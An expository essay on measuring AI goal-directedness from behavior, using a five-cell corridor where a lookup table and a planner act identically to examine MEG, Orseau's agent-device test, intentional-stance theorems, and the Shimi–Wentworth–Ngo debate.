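# Lookup Tables, Planners and the Limits of Measuring Agency from Behavior

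## A table and a planner that take the same actions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define it roughly this way in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook, and they admit that the definition is loose. A pocket calculator qualifies because it responds to "2 + 2 =" with "4", but calling it an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. When researchers discuss how much agency a system has, they usually mean the narrower property of goal-directedness, or how far the system pursues goals. Several groups have tried to quantify this in recent years.

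Any numerical measure of agency based on behavior has to deal with the fact that, in a small world, a lookup table and a planner can act identically. The table stores an action for every situation it can meet, while the planner chooses each action by looking ahead to what the alternatives would lead to. Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of two tic-tac-toe players that make exactly the same moves. One runs minimax, an algorithm that searches the game's possible continuations on the assumption that the opponent replies as well as possible. The other looks up each move in a large table. Intuitively, the minimax player is goal-driven and the table player is not.

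People want to measure agency mostly for practical reasons. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that the same drone might carry a pizza or a bomb, and that the difference lies in its goal, so people who worry about safety would like definitions of "goal" precise enough to measure with. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, hope that a measure would let researchers and companies track how goal-directed their systems are. Another reason is to clear up confusion about terms. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent", and the label may cover both a system that merely calls a tool and one that pursues a long objective on its own.

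### The corridor

A much smaller example than tic-tac-toe will do. Five cells are in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A system starts on cell 3 and makes exactly two moves, each one cell to the left or right, before the run ends. It receives a reward of 1 if it ends on cell 5 and nothing otherwise.

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the corridor, this is the cell and the number of moves left. The cell alone is not enough, because a run starts in cell 3 with two moves left and can also end there with none. An *action* is one of the options the system has in a state, here left or right. The *environment* consists of the rules for which states follow from which actions and what rewards come with them.

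An environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, if the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on earlier states or actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an MDP as (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, r is the reward, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor, moves never misfire, so T is always 0 or 1. The only reward comes at the end, so γ can be set to 1 and ignored.

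A *gridworld* is an MDP whose states are squares on a grid and whose actions are steps between neighboring squares. The corridor is a gridworld one square high. Researchers like gridworlds because standard algorithms find the best action in every square, so they can compare a system's actions with an exact answer. Arghal and colleagues put a language model into grids with walls, up to 15 by 15 squares in size. MacDermott and colleagues' running example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid and may or may not go toward the cheese.

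A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For the corridor, the natural choice is the same as the reward, 1 for ending on cell 5 and 0 otherwise. Reward and utility can differ when nobody knows what a system is pursuing, because the reward belongs to the environment, whereas a utility function can be an observer's guess about the system. For example, an observer could guess that the system in the corridor is trying to reach cell 1.

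A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). If a system cannot observe the whole state, the rule instead gives probabilities after each history of observations. Two policies are the same if their probabilities agree, whether they come from a neural network, a coin or a person with a notebook.

### The planner

A *planner* is a mechanism that generates candidate actions, predicts their results with a model of the world, scores the results against a goal, and compares the scores to choose an action. *Internal search* is the generating, predicting and comparing that a planner does while running. A *world model* is stored information that can be used to predict the results of actions. In the corridor, the world model needs only two facts, that moving left subtracts one from the cell number and that moving right adds one.

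On cell 3 with two moves to go, the planner lists every sequence of two moves, follows each through the model, and scores the cell where it ends.

| Sequence | Cells | Ends on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| left, right | 3, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| right, left | 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| right, right | 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 1 |

Only the sequence "right, right" scores above 0, so the planner chooses it and moves right to cell 4. With one move to go, it runs the procedure again on the two remaining sequences. Moving left would end on cell 3 and score 0, while moving right would end on cell 5 and score 1, so it moves right.

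The planner never reaches cell 2 with one move to go by its own moves, but we still need to specify what it would do if someone placed it there. Left leads to cell 1 and right to cell 3, both worth nothing, so the moves tie. Suppose the planner breaks ties by going right.

### The table

A *lookup table*, or table for short, is a mechanism that stores an action, or action probabilities, for each input and retrieves it without further computation. The easiest way to get a good one for the corridor is to copy the planner. Five cells and two possible counts of moves to go make ten combinations, but from cell 3 only three of them can come up before the run ends. Run the planner once in each of the three and write down what it does:

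| State | Stored action |
|---|---|
| cell 3, two moves to go | right |
| cell 2, one move to go | right |
| cell 4, one move to go | right |

The table now has the same policy as the planner, by construction. In each of the three states where they have to act, both programs go right with probability 1. If the planner had broken ties by tossing a coin, the table's row for cell 2 would hold the probabilities ½ and ½, and the policies would still be the same.

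The programs have little else in common. The planner stores the effect of each move, the goal and the tie rule, while the table stores only three actions. The table doesn't refer to cell 5 or record where moving right from cell 4 leads. During a run, the planner simulates ten moves, eight for its first decision and two for its second, while the table looks up two actions.

That gap in running time widens quickly. With twenty moves to go there are 2²⁰ sequences, a little over a million, and a planner that lists them all must finish the list before taking its first step. A more efficient planner would reuse its results wherever several routes pass through the same cell, but it would still do work that the table skips. So when a system has to respond fast, engineers often do the planning beforehand and let the system act from stored results.

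The search did take place, but earlier and in a different program. Filling in the table's three rows took twelve simulated moves. One reader of Shah's essay suggested that goal-directed behavior might be involved in making the table, if not in using it. The reply was that a goal had indeed determined which of all the possible behaviors was selected, but that the goal need not be inside the system that acts.

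From here on, "table" means a program that retrieves its actions from storage, because one can write down any system's behavior as a table. Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, from the agent program, which is the code that produces that action. In principle, an experimenter could tabulate a planner's agent function by trying every possible input and recording the response. That table would describe the planner's behavior, but the planner would still choose its actions by planning.

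Other programs can have this policy too. All three rows of the table hold the same action, so a program consisting of the single instruction "return right" has the same policy without searching or consulting any rows. The textbook distinction between reactive and deliberative architectures, which Lassiter and Bent review, captures some of these differences. A reactive design applies condition-action rules without an internal representation of its environment, whereas a deliberative design reasons with such a representation. Many working systems combine storage and search. A chess program, for example, typically looks some moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function prepared in advance.

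### Three kinds of sameness

"They behave the same" can mean at least three things, and arguments about tables and planners go wrong when the meaning shifts halfway through.

"The same actions" can mean that two systems took the same actions on one run. A *trajectory* is the record of each state and action in a run, and two systems with matching trajectories may still act differently in states that neither visited. If we change the corridor table's row for cell 2 from right to left, a run from cell 3 still goes 3, 4, 5, because it never reaches cell 2. An interactive web page, *Levels of Agency Demo*, gives another example with three simulated agents and a piece of food. One agent always returns "right", and in the first simulation it is indistinguishable from the two smarter ones.

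A stronger claim is that two systems have *the same policy in one environment*, meaning that they give every action the same probability in every state the environment can produce, whether or not they visit that state. The original table and the planner have the same policy. The altered table's policy differs from theirs, although it earns just as much reward, since no reward can be obtained from cell 2. To establish by observation that two systems have the same policy, one has to put each system in every state, and do so many times if its choices are random.

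The strongest claim is that two systems have *the same policy in every possible environment*. This only makes sense if the environment counts as an input to the policy. Suppose π(a | s, e) is the probability of action a in state s when the rules and rewards are those of environment e. Two systems are the same in this sense if these probabilities agree for every s and every e. The corridor table and the planner are not, because the table's entries don't change with e. If the reward moves to cell 1, the two act differently. The web page allows a similar test by letting the visitor draw a wall. Two of its agents act identically in the second simulation, but drawing a wall between them and the food shows that one plans ahead while the other just heads for the food.

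This definition depends on something conveying the new rules to the planner. If its programmer hard-coded cell 5 as the goal and nobody edits that line, the planner will keep moving to the right even after the reward has moved, exactly like the table. A comparison across environments therefore always compares systems together with some channel that informs them of the change, and an experimenter can rig the result by giving that channel to only one system.

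Two programs can agree in every environment and still be different programs. For example, two planners with the same tie rule will always agree, even if one follows each sequence to its end before starting another and the other extends all of its sequences one step at a time. A table can also match the planner everywhere if the only possible environments are the five corridors that have the reward on cell 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The table would have fifteen rows, three for each position of the reward, and would receive that position as part of its input. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes the general point that many internal mechanisms can produce the same behavior. A program that solves mazes may be running a depth-first search, or it may have a good set of heuristics.

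### Three kinds of evidence

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) divides attempts to detect goals into behavioral and mechanistic ones. Tests in which the experimenter changes something and watches what happens are worth treating as a third group.

A *behavioral measure* is a score computed only from a system's actions or policy and a description of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues propose one such measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's policy by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function.

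An *interventional criterion* tests whether a policy adapts when someone changes the goal, the rules or the effects of actions. Naturalists ran tests like this on animals long before computers existed. Russell and Norvig retell the story of the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then comes out to drag the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step and repeats the routine from there, even after dozens of repetitions.

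A *mechanistic criterion* depends on the computation inside the system. For the corridor programs, we can check this by reading a few lines of code. A trained neural network's algorithm is not written out in code like this, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to infer it from the network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of that field, distinguishes the pattern of a network's outputs, which behavioral evaluation records, from the mechanism that produces them.

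Arghal and colleagues used all three on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI that received each grid as text and moved one square at a time. They compared its moves with the best available ones. They then reflected and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal. In some grids they placed a key but no door for it to open, and the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. They also trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a chosen piece of information from a network's internal activity, to recover the model's position, its upcoming moves and the location of the goal.

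## Why scores computed from actions come out equal

Arghal and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's policy by counting how often it chose each action across its runs on a grid. They calculated what share of its moves were optimal, how random its choices were, and how far its policy was from the best one. Any other system with the same record of moves would have received the same scores, including a search program or a lookup table.

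The reasoning is short enough to write out in full. Suppose that a score G depends only on a policy π and an environment E. Let the table have policy π₁ and the planner policy π₂. If π₁ = π₂, then

G(π₁, E) = G(π₂, E),

because a function can't return two different values for the same inputs. G can be as sophisticated as anyone likes. It can involve utility functions, causal models or a neural network trained to recognize agents, and the conclusion still holds as long as π and E are its only inputs.

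For the argument to hold, the two systems must have the same policy in E, but their policies can differ in other environments. If the score is computed from a single recorded run, they only need to take the same actions in that run. If the systems choose actions partly at random, their recorded runs can differ, and so can estimates based on those runs, but the estimates approach the same value as the number of runs grows.

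Measures built for different purposes give equal scores to agents that behave identically. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared measures of autonomy on small artificial networks. One was the mutual information between an agent's sensors and its motors, which is how much the sensor readings reduce uncertainty about the movement that follows. Albantakis points out that two agents with identical input-output behavior must get the same value. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares sampling reward functions at random with sampling policies at random, and its score also depends only on the policy and its MDP.

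### MEG in the corridor

MacDermott and colleagues based MEG on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The calculation starts with a utility function U and a prediction of how a system pursuing U would act.

A system can pursue U competently or badly, so one prediction isn't enough. For every level of average utility that some policy can attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that attains it, on the grounds that a less random one would smuggle in further assumptions. In an MDP, all of these policies have the same form, the *soft-optimal policy*, and differ only in a number β, the *rationality parameter*. For a single decision, the soft-optimal policy is

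π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β · E[U | a′, s]),

where E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of taking action a in state s. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best actions, and a negative β favors the worst ones. When there are several decisions, one works backward from the last, and the value of an earlier action includes what the same soft-optimal policy could go on to gain afterward.

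The definition of MEG is then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

Here |A| is the number of available actions, and the logarithms are natural. The first logarithm is higher when the soft-optimal policy gives a higher probability to the action the system took. The second subtracts the score from treating all actions as equally likely. E_π averages over the runs that the system's policy produces. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm for this calculation takes an MDP and a policy as inputs, but not the system's program.

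MacDermott and colleagues work through a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and makes one move. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has β = ln 2. Then exp(β) is 2 and exp(−β) is ½, so the predicted probability of going toward the cheese is 2 / (2 + ½), or 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, under this prediction and ln ½, or −0.69, under a coin toss. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, an infinite β predicts it perfectly, and its MEG is ln 2, or 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts it just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would make its score negative.

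For the corridor, let the utility be 1 for ending on cell 5 and 0 otherwise. On cell 4 with one move to go, moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0, so the soft-optimal policy goes right with probability e^β / (e^β + 1). One step earlier, on cell 3, the calculation weights the right move by e^β + 1 and the left move by 2, because both moves from cell 2 are worth nothing. The soft-optimal policy therefore goes right with probability (e^β + 1) / (e^β + 3). Multiplying the two gives a probability of e^β / (e^β + 3) for "right, right", compared with ¼ for random moves. For any given β, the prediction then beats chance by ln[4e^β / (e^β + 3)]:

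| β | Probability of "right, right" | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1.39 |

The maximum is ln 4, which equals 2 ln 2 or about 1.39, and this is the planner's MEG. The same calculation gives the table the same score, and the program that consists only of "return right" also scores 1.39. None of them could score higher, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG can't exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions. They also define a version of MEG for an unknown utility function, which takes the highest MEG over a class of candidate functions. The three programs score the same on this version too, because their scores are equal under each candidate.

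The score depends on the environment as well as the policy. If ending on cell 3 also earned a reward of 1, "right, right" would be one of three successful sequences, and the same policy would score ln(4/3), about 0.29. MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 gridworld with a cliff along the top. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and scored an optimal policy each time. MEG for the stated goal fell as the goal got easier, since doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine an extreme case in which the mouse's grid has no cheese. Every policy then scores 0, so the score can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about.

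### Rows that never come up

MEG also gives equal scores to many systems whose policies differ. Its definition averages over the states a system visits, so unvisited states have zero weight. For example, the corridor table still scores 1.39 if its row for cell 2 is changed from right to left.

This is harmless in the original corridor, but suppose that ending on cell 1 now carries a penalty of 100. A planner placed on cell 2 with one move remaining would go right, while the altered table would move to cell 1 and incur the penalty. Both still score 1.39, because both go right twice from cell 3, and a large enough β still gives those moves a predicted probability near 1. A table could contain many such rows without changing its MEG.

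A change to the starting row has the opposite effect. If only the row for cell 3 changes from right to left in the original corridor and table, the table moves to cell 2 and back to cell 3. Three of the four sequences miss cell 5, and the best prediction (with β at minus infinity) gives each of the three a probability of ⅓. The score drops from 1.39 to ln(4/3), or 0.29, although the other two rows are unchanged.

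MacDermott and colleagues discuss this weakness. MEG measures how well a utility function predicts behavior in the situations a policy normally encounters, so two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that one might find a system's "true" goals by seeing how its behavior changes under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do in other work.

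They also think that looking inside a system could have advantages. If researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithm a neural network has learned, they might discover which variables it is directed toward, and the answer might still hold when the situation changes. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues judged that this kind of work was in its infancy and that behavioral measures were more tractable for the time being.

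### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a measure that compares the table and the planner as rival explanations of what an observer sees. In their simulator, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a walled grid that has four balloons of different colors at fixed places. From the triangle's path, they calculate the probability that it is an "agent" heading for a balloon rather than a "device" that merely reacts to what is in front of it.

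Each device in this experiment is a lookup table that stores one of four moves for each input. An input combines the kind of cell ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) with the last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 inputs, so there are 4²⁴ possible tables, or about 280 trillion. One of them makes the triangle follow the walls.

An agent is a planner with one of four goals. For each balloon, Orseau and colleagues compute the best moves from every cell. They then assume the system makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε.

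The observer doesn't know which table or balloon to consider, so each hypothesis has to average over its possibilities. For devices, which may also make errors, averaging gives each move probability ¼ the first time an input comes up. If the input has come up n times and the same move has followed each time, that move has probability (n + 1) / (n + 4). For agents, Orseau and colleagues weight the four balloons equally and treat every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A path of T moves, each the only best move toward the same balloon, then has a probability of at least ¼ · 1 / (T + 1).

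Both hypotheses start with a probability of ½. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

Orseau and colleagues report the probabilities on the right as negative log likelihoods. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
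| In circles for 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| To the blue balloon in 66 moves, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, slightly |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of more than 900 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. For the circles, the odds are hundreds of millions to 1 in favor of a device. In a tight circle of up, right, down, left, the last move always determines the next one, so a table needs only four rows and the predictions improve with each lap. Circling also makes no sense as an attempt to reach a balloon. The device hypothesis does worse on the way to the magenta balloon because a device's input doesn't include its position. Its table can't make it turn at one spot on an empty floor and go straight at another that gives the same input.

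The straight path can also be stored in a different sort of table, with one row for each move in order. When a program runs from this table, the triangle follows the same path to the magenta balloon, so the likelihoods are still 18.16 and 11.31 and the verdict is still "agent". The original setup was similar, since the simulator lets an experimenter make the triangle follow a sequence of moves. The agent hypothesis can win without a planner ever running, because the calculation compares two descriptions of the path and uses no information about the mechanism that produced it.

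The agent hypothesis still scores much better if we add replay tables to the comparison. One might object to their absence from the 4²⁴ devices, whose rows are indexed by the cell ahead and the last move rather than by the number of the move. If every possible list of T moves gets equal weight, each has a probability of 1 / 4^T, which gives a negative log likelihood of 27.7 for a path of 20 moves. Under the agent hypothesis, the figure is at most 4.4 if each move is the only best one toward the balloon. The agent hypothesis scores better because it only requires picking out one balloon of four, while a replay table requires specifying 20 separate moves. Someone who had read the program would give all the weight to the replay table, but they would be using information that isn't in the path.

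Whether a path counts as the work of a device or an agent does depend on which descriptions the observer is willing to consider. In another of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, then changes course for the green one. The hypothesis of an agent with a single fixed goal scores 92.14, worse than the device hypothesis at 64.49. If the agent may switch goals, the agent hypothesis improves to 30.30 and becomes the better explanation.

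Orseau and colleagues don't regard this as a malfunction. They present the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge, and they expect some purely reactive systems to count as agents. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays at a high level even without AlphaGo's usual tree search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

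### Every deterministic policy suits some goal

With only four balloons, the list of possible goals is very short. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider what happens without such a restriction. They represent a system as a *transducer*, which receives inputs and produces outputs, possibly at random, and whose future responses can depend on everything that has happened so far. Two machines with different internal workings are the same transducer if they respond in the same way to every sequence of inputs. The observer in this setting knows more than they could learn by watching the system, because they also know how it would respond to inputs that never arrive.

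The observer tries to interpret the system as pursuing a goal. For this purpose, McGregor and colleagues define a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that also emits a signal whenever the system succeeds at something. A system is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. The observer can then consistently say that the system believes it is in this environment and wants this kind of success, even if the real environment is completely different.

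Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. A deterministic system, which always responds to the same history in the same way, is also the *only* optimal policy for some teleo-environment. A random policy is never the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so are the policies in it.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves the stronger result by constructing the required teleo-environment for any deterministic policy. At every step, the system has a ¾ chance of success as long as it has acted exactly as the policy prescribes. After its first deviation, it can never succeed. A system that follows the policy will eventually succeed with probability 1, because the chance of failing n times in a row is (¼)ⁿ. A system that deviates on its first move gets only one chance and succeeds with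 probability ¾. A later deviation, or one that happens only sometimes, still leaves some possibility of never succeeding. The same construction works for the corridor planner, the program "return right", or a table filled in by coin tosses.

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognize agents by special features of their behavior. They name Orseau and colleagues' method as one it challenges, and in their second paper they question whether observers can tell agents from non-agents this way even in principle. If "agent" means a system that is optimal for some goal in some environment, every deterministic device is an agent.

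This doesn't invalidate the numbers for the balloons. Orseau and colleagues get different verdicts for different paths because they allow only four goals, all in the environment where the triangle really is, and because a hypothesis with more possibilities gives each one less probability on average. The theorem shows that the different verdicts depend on these restrictions. Without them, one could explain any path by saying that the system wanted to take exactly that path, an explanation as long as the table it replaces. MacDermott and colleagues run into the same problem, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG if the permitted utility functions can refer to the system's own actions. They avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the squares of a grid, and note that penalizing complicated utility functions is an alternative.

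McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't yet identify the better of two interpretations. They doubt it would often be useful to explain a real system as believing that it must act just as it does. They suspect the answer involves limits on memory and other resources, which they have only begun to study.

### Giving the measure more to work with

The measure can give the corridor's table and planner different scores only if it has some input on which they differ. The easiest one to supply is another environment. If the reward moves to cell 1 and both programs are told, the planner goes left twice and gets a MEG score of 1.39 for the new goal. The table's rows don't include the reward's position, so it goes right twice and scores 0.29. Over the two corridors, the planner totals 2.77 and the table 1.67. The invariance argument still applies to systems with the same policy in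 both corridors, such as the planner and the fifteen-row table that covers every position of the reward, so their totals are equal.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models in Blocksworld, on tasks like building a tower from blocks. A model might build a poor tower because it isn't really trying, or because it is bad at measuring blocks. So the paper uses other tasks to measure the model's capabilities, and compares its performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of them. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than random actions. Two systems that build identical towers can therefore get different scores if their capabilities differ. A lookup table that contained good towers but failed the capability tests could even score above 1, which, under the paper's interpretation, would mean that its capabilities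 had been misjudged.

*Running time* would also separate the corridor programs, since the table computes less during a run. But a programmer could slow the table down with a pointless loop, so the measure would have to account for what the system does with the time. Orseau and colleagues discuss a "speed prior", which favors explanations that produce the observed actions with little computation. It doesn't help here because it depends on the computation in the observer's candidate explanations, not on how long the actual system took.

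Memory can change how a given policy should score. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle from decision theory about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. The driver wants the second exit but can't remember having passed any, so has to turn off with the same probability p at every exit. The chance of success is (1 − p)p, which is highest at p = ½, where it is only ¼. A driver who could count to two would always succeed. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the best policy for the driver without memory but a poor one for the driver who can count, and a measure can take this into account only if its inputs include how much each driver can remember.

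*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by how they process information. Class I systems have no memory and only react to input. Class II systems have internal states that carry information forward, but they follow fixed rules. Class III systems change their own rules through their activity, which Kagan and colleagues consider necessary but not sufficient for agency. Knowing how the two programs process information doesn't favor the corridor's planner, because its rules are as fixed as the table's, so neither program reaches Class III.

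Tests that use internal states may also fail to distinguish a lookup table from a planner. The test in Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) requires a complete description of a machine: its internal states, how inputs change them, and which action each state produces. It checks whether the states can be read as beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, and whether the actions are optimal given those beliefs and some goal. This is much stricter than observing actions, but the corridor table still seems to pass. We can read its current input, "cell 4, one move to go", as a belief that this is its situation, and the action it retrieves is optimal for reaching cell 5. The test doesn't require the machine to have found that action by search.

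Albantakis found internal measures that distinguish between successful systems. She evolved small networks with up to four hidden units to follow a path on a grid, and 97 of them completed every path in training. Some had loops among their hidden units, while in others the signals between units ran in only one direction. Integrated information, which measures how far the parts of a system constrain each other as a whole, is zero by definition for one-directional networks and can be positive for networks with loops. She concludes that two systems with equivalent behavior may differ widely in autonomy. But this measure detects a pattern of wiring, and a loop doesn't show that a network is searching. MacDermott and colleagues plan to include internal states in MEG by using utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

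The last possibility is to consider a system's *training history*, or more generally how it came to exist. Biehl and Virgo mention a definition of agents that takes the creation process into account, and contrast it with their own, which doesn't. History can distinguish even identical programs. We filled in the corridor table by copying a planner, but someone who tossed a coin for each of its three rows would have a one in eight chance of producing the same table.

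## Whether the equal score is a fault in the measure

Whether MEG's equal scores for the table and the planner are a defect depends on what we want "goal-directedness" to mean. If it is a pattern in what a system does, two systems that do the same things are equally goal-directed, and a measure that separated them would be wrong. If it is a feature of how a system arrives at its actions, MEG doesn't measure it. Philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1980s, though mostly about belief and intelligence rather than goals.

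### The intentional stance

MacDermott and colleagues took the idea behind MEG from Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting from its material makeup and the laws of physics. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This is how people predict that a chess computer will leave a knight alone if capturing it would mean losing a rook.

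For Dennett, a believer just is a system whose behavior this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously". He doesn't think this makes everything a believer. We could predict that the lectern in a lecture hall will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. But Dennett argues that this prediction tells us nothing we didn't already know, since we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. McGregor and colleagues' construction, in which a system wants to act exactly as it does, has the same weakness.

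Dennett also argues that the intentional stance is more than an aid for observers who can't do the physics. Suppose that Martians could predict the stock market particle by particle. They would foresee the exact finger movements of a broker phoning in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett considers this pattern perfectly objective, although it can be described only in terms of beliefs and desires. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is a matter of fact.

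On this account, the equal scores are correct. "It is trying to reach cell 5" predicts the corridor's table exactly as well as it predicts the planner. But attributing that goal adds little in either case, because "it goes right" predicts the behavior just as well. In a single corridor, both programs are roughly like the lectern. Attributing a goal becomes useful when the reward can move, because it then predicts that the planner will turn around. It also predicts what the fifteen-row table will do, but not the three-row table, which keeps going right.

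Dennett thinks we can also infer something about a system's internals from rich behavior. He starts with a thermostat, to which we might grant half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. With different attachments, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states have little to do with rooms in particular. He then adds an eye to spot shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to shop for fuel. Each addition requires more complicated machinery and leaves fewer other jobs the device could do unchanged. A behavioral criterion therefore constrains what a genuine believer can be like inside if the behavior is varied, but two moves along a corridor are not varied enough.

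### Shimi's argument from prediction

In 2020 Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued that goal-directedness in particular should depend only on behavior. He started from two questions Shah had raised: whether advanced AI must be goal-directed, and whether making it less so would make it safer. In both, goal-directedness is meant to predict either safety or competitiveness (how well a system performs next to the alternatives). Shimi observed that these depend on what a system does, not on what is inside it. Two systems that behaved identically would therefore be equally safe and equally competitive, so if their goal-directedness differed, the difference would predict neither. He concluded that they must be equally goal-directed, even if one contains a big lookup table and the other a little person working the controls.

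Shimi still proposed using a system's internals to compute goal-directedness, though not to define it, because its source code is often the only evidence available. Similarly, a bridge's maximum load is the most weight it can bear without collapsing, but engineers calculate it from the drawings instead of loading the bridge until it collapses.

Shimi used "behavior" to mean everything a system would do in every environment. No test observes all of this, and he called such knowledge completely impossible because it might take infinite computation and storage. The corridor's planner and its three-row table behave differently once the reward moves, so his principle doesn't require them to be equally goal-directed. We can't repair the argument by considering only one environment, because two systems that match there may differ in safety elsewhere. By Shimi's standard, a measure would be at fault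 if it gave different scores to two systems that match everywhere, such as two planners that examine the same sequences in a different order.

### Two replies

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, objected to the logic of the argument even for systems whose behavior matches everywhere. Suppose we want to predict whether something is "foo" from whether it is "bar". If being foo depends only on size, not on redness, it doesn't follow that being bar also depends only on size. That would follow if size made things bar and being bar made them foo, but being bar could instead affect size. Wentworth thinks goal-directedness similarly causes behavior, which then makes a system safe or dangerous.

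In a more familiar case, whether a patient keeps the household awake depends only on the coughing. A chest infection is a good predictor of a bad night, but nobody would define an infection as a kind of coughing, and someone with an allergy may cough just as much.

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, disputed a different step, Shimi's acknowledged assumption that different levels of goal-directedness always come with different levels of safety or competitiveness. Ngo replied that goal-directedness was never meant to determine these on its own. He compared it to anger, which helps predict whether someone is safe to be around, although one of two equally angry people may be too tired to fight. By the same reasoning, a furious but exhausted person might be as harmless as a mildly annoyed one, but we wouldn't conclude that they were equally angry.

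Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed, but he kept its conclusion. He still wanted to give two systems the same goal-directedness if they have the same behavior. He said that if someone would act identically in all situations whether truly angry or just pretending, the difference doesn't matter for predicting whether they'll throw a punch.

I think it would be a mistake to read these replies as a refutation of behavioral definitions.

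Wentworth and Ngo showed that a behavioral definition of goal-directedness doesn't follow from the concept's usefulness for prediction, though Wentworth remained open to other reasons for one. But he wanted the concept for another purpose. Building AI that does what humans want presupposes that humans want things, and he found it much less clear that a definition for that purpose should be behavioral. He suggested that if Shimi's notion left out much of what people usually mean by goal-directedness, it needed another name. Shimi answered that he did hope to capture the human case but expected to learn a lot from simpler systems.

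Ngo also objected to the lookup table itself. He didn't see how anyone could construct two generally intelligent systems with identical behavior unless they did basically the same thinking. An infinite table could match the behavior without the thinking in theory, but he thought it was too remote from anything we might encounter to shape an everyday concept. He compared bringing it up to telling a rocket builder, who needs to know that an engine is longer than a door handle, that both would have the same length at the speed of light.

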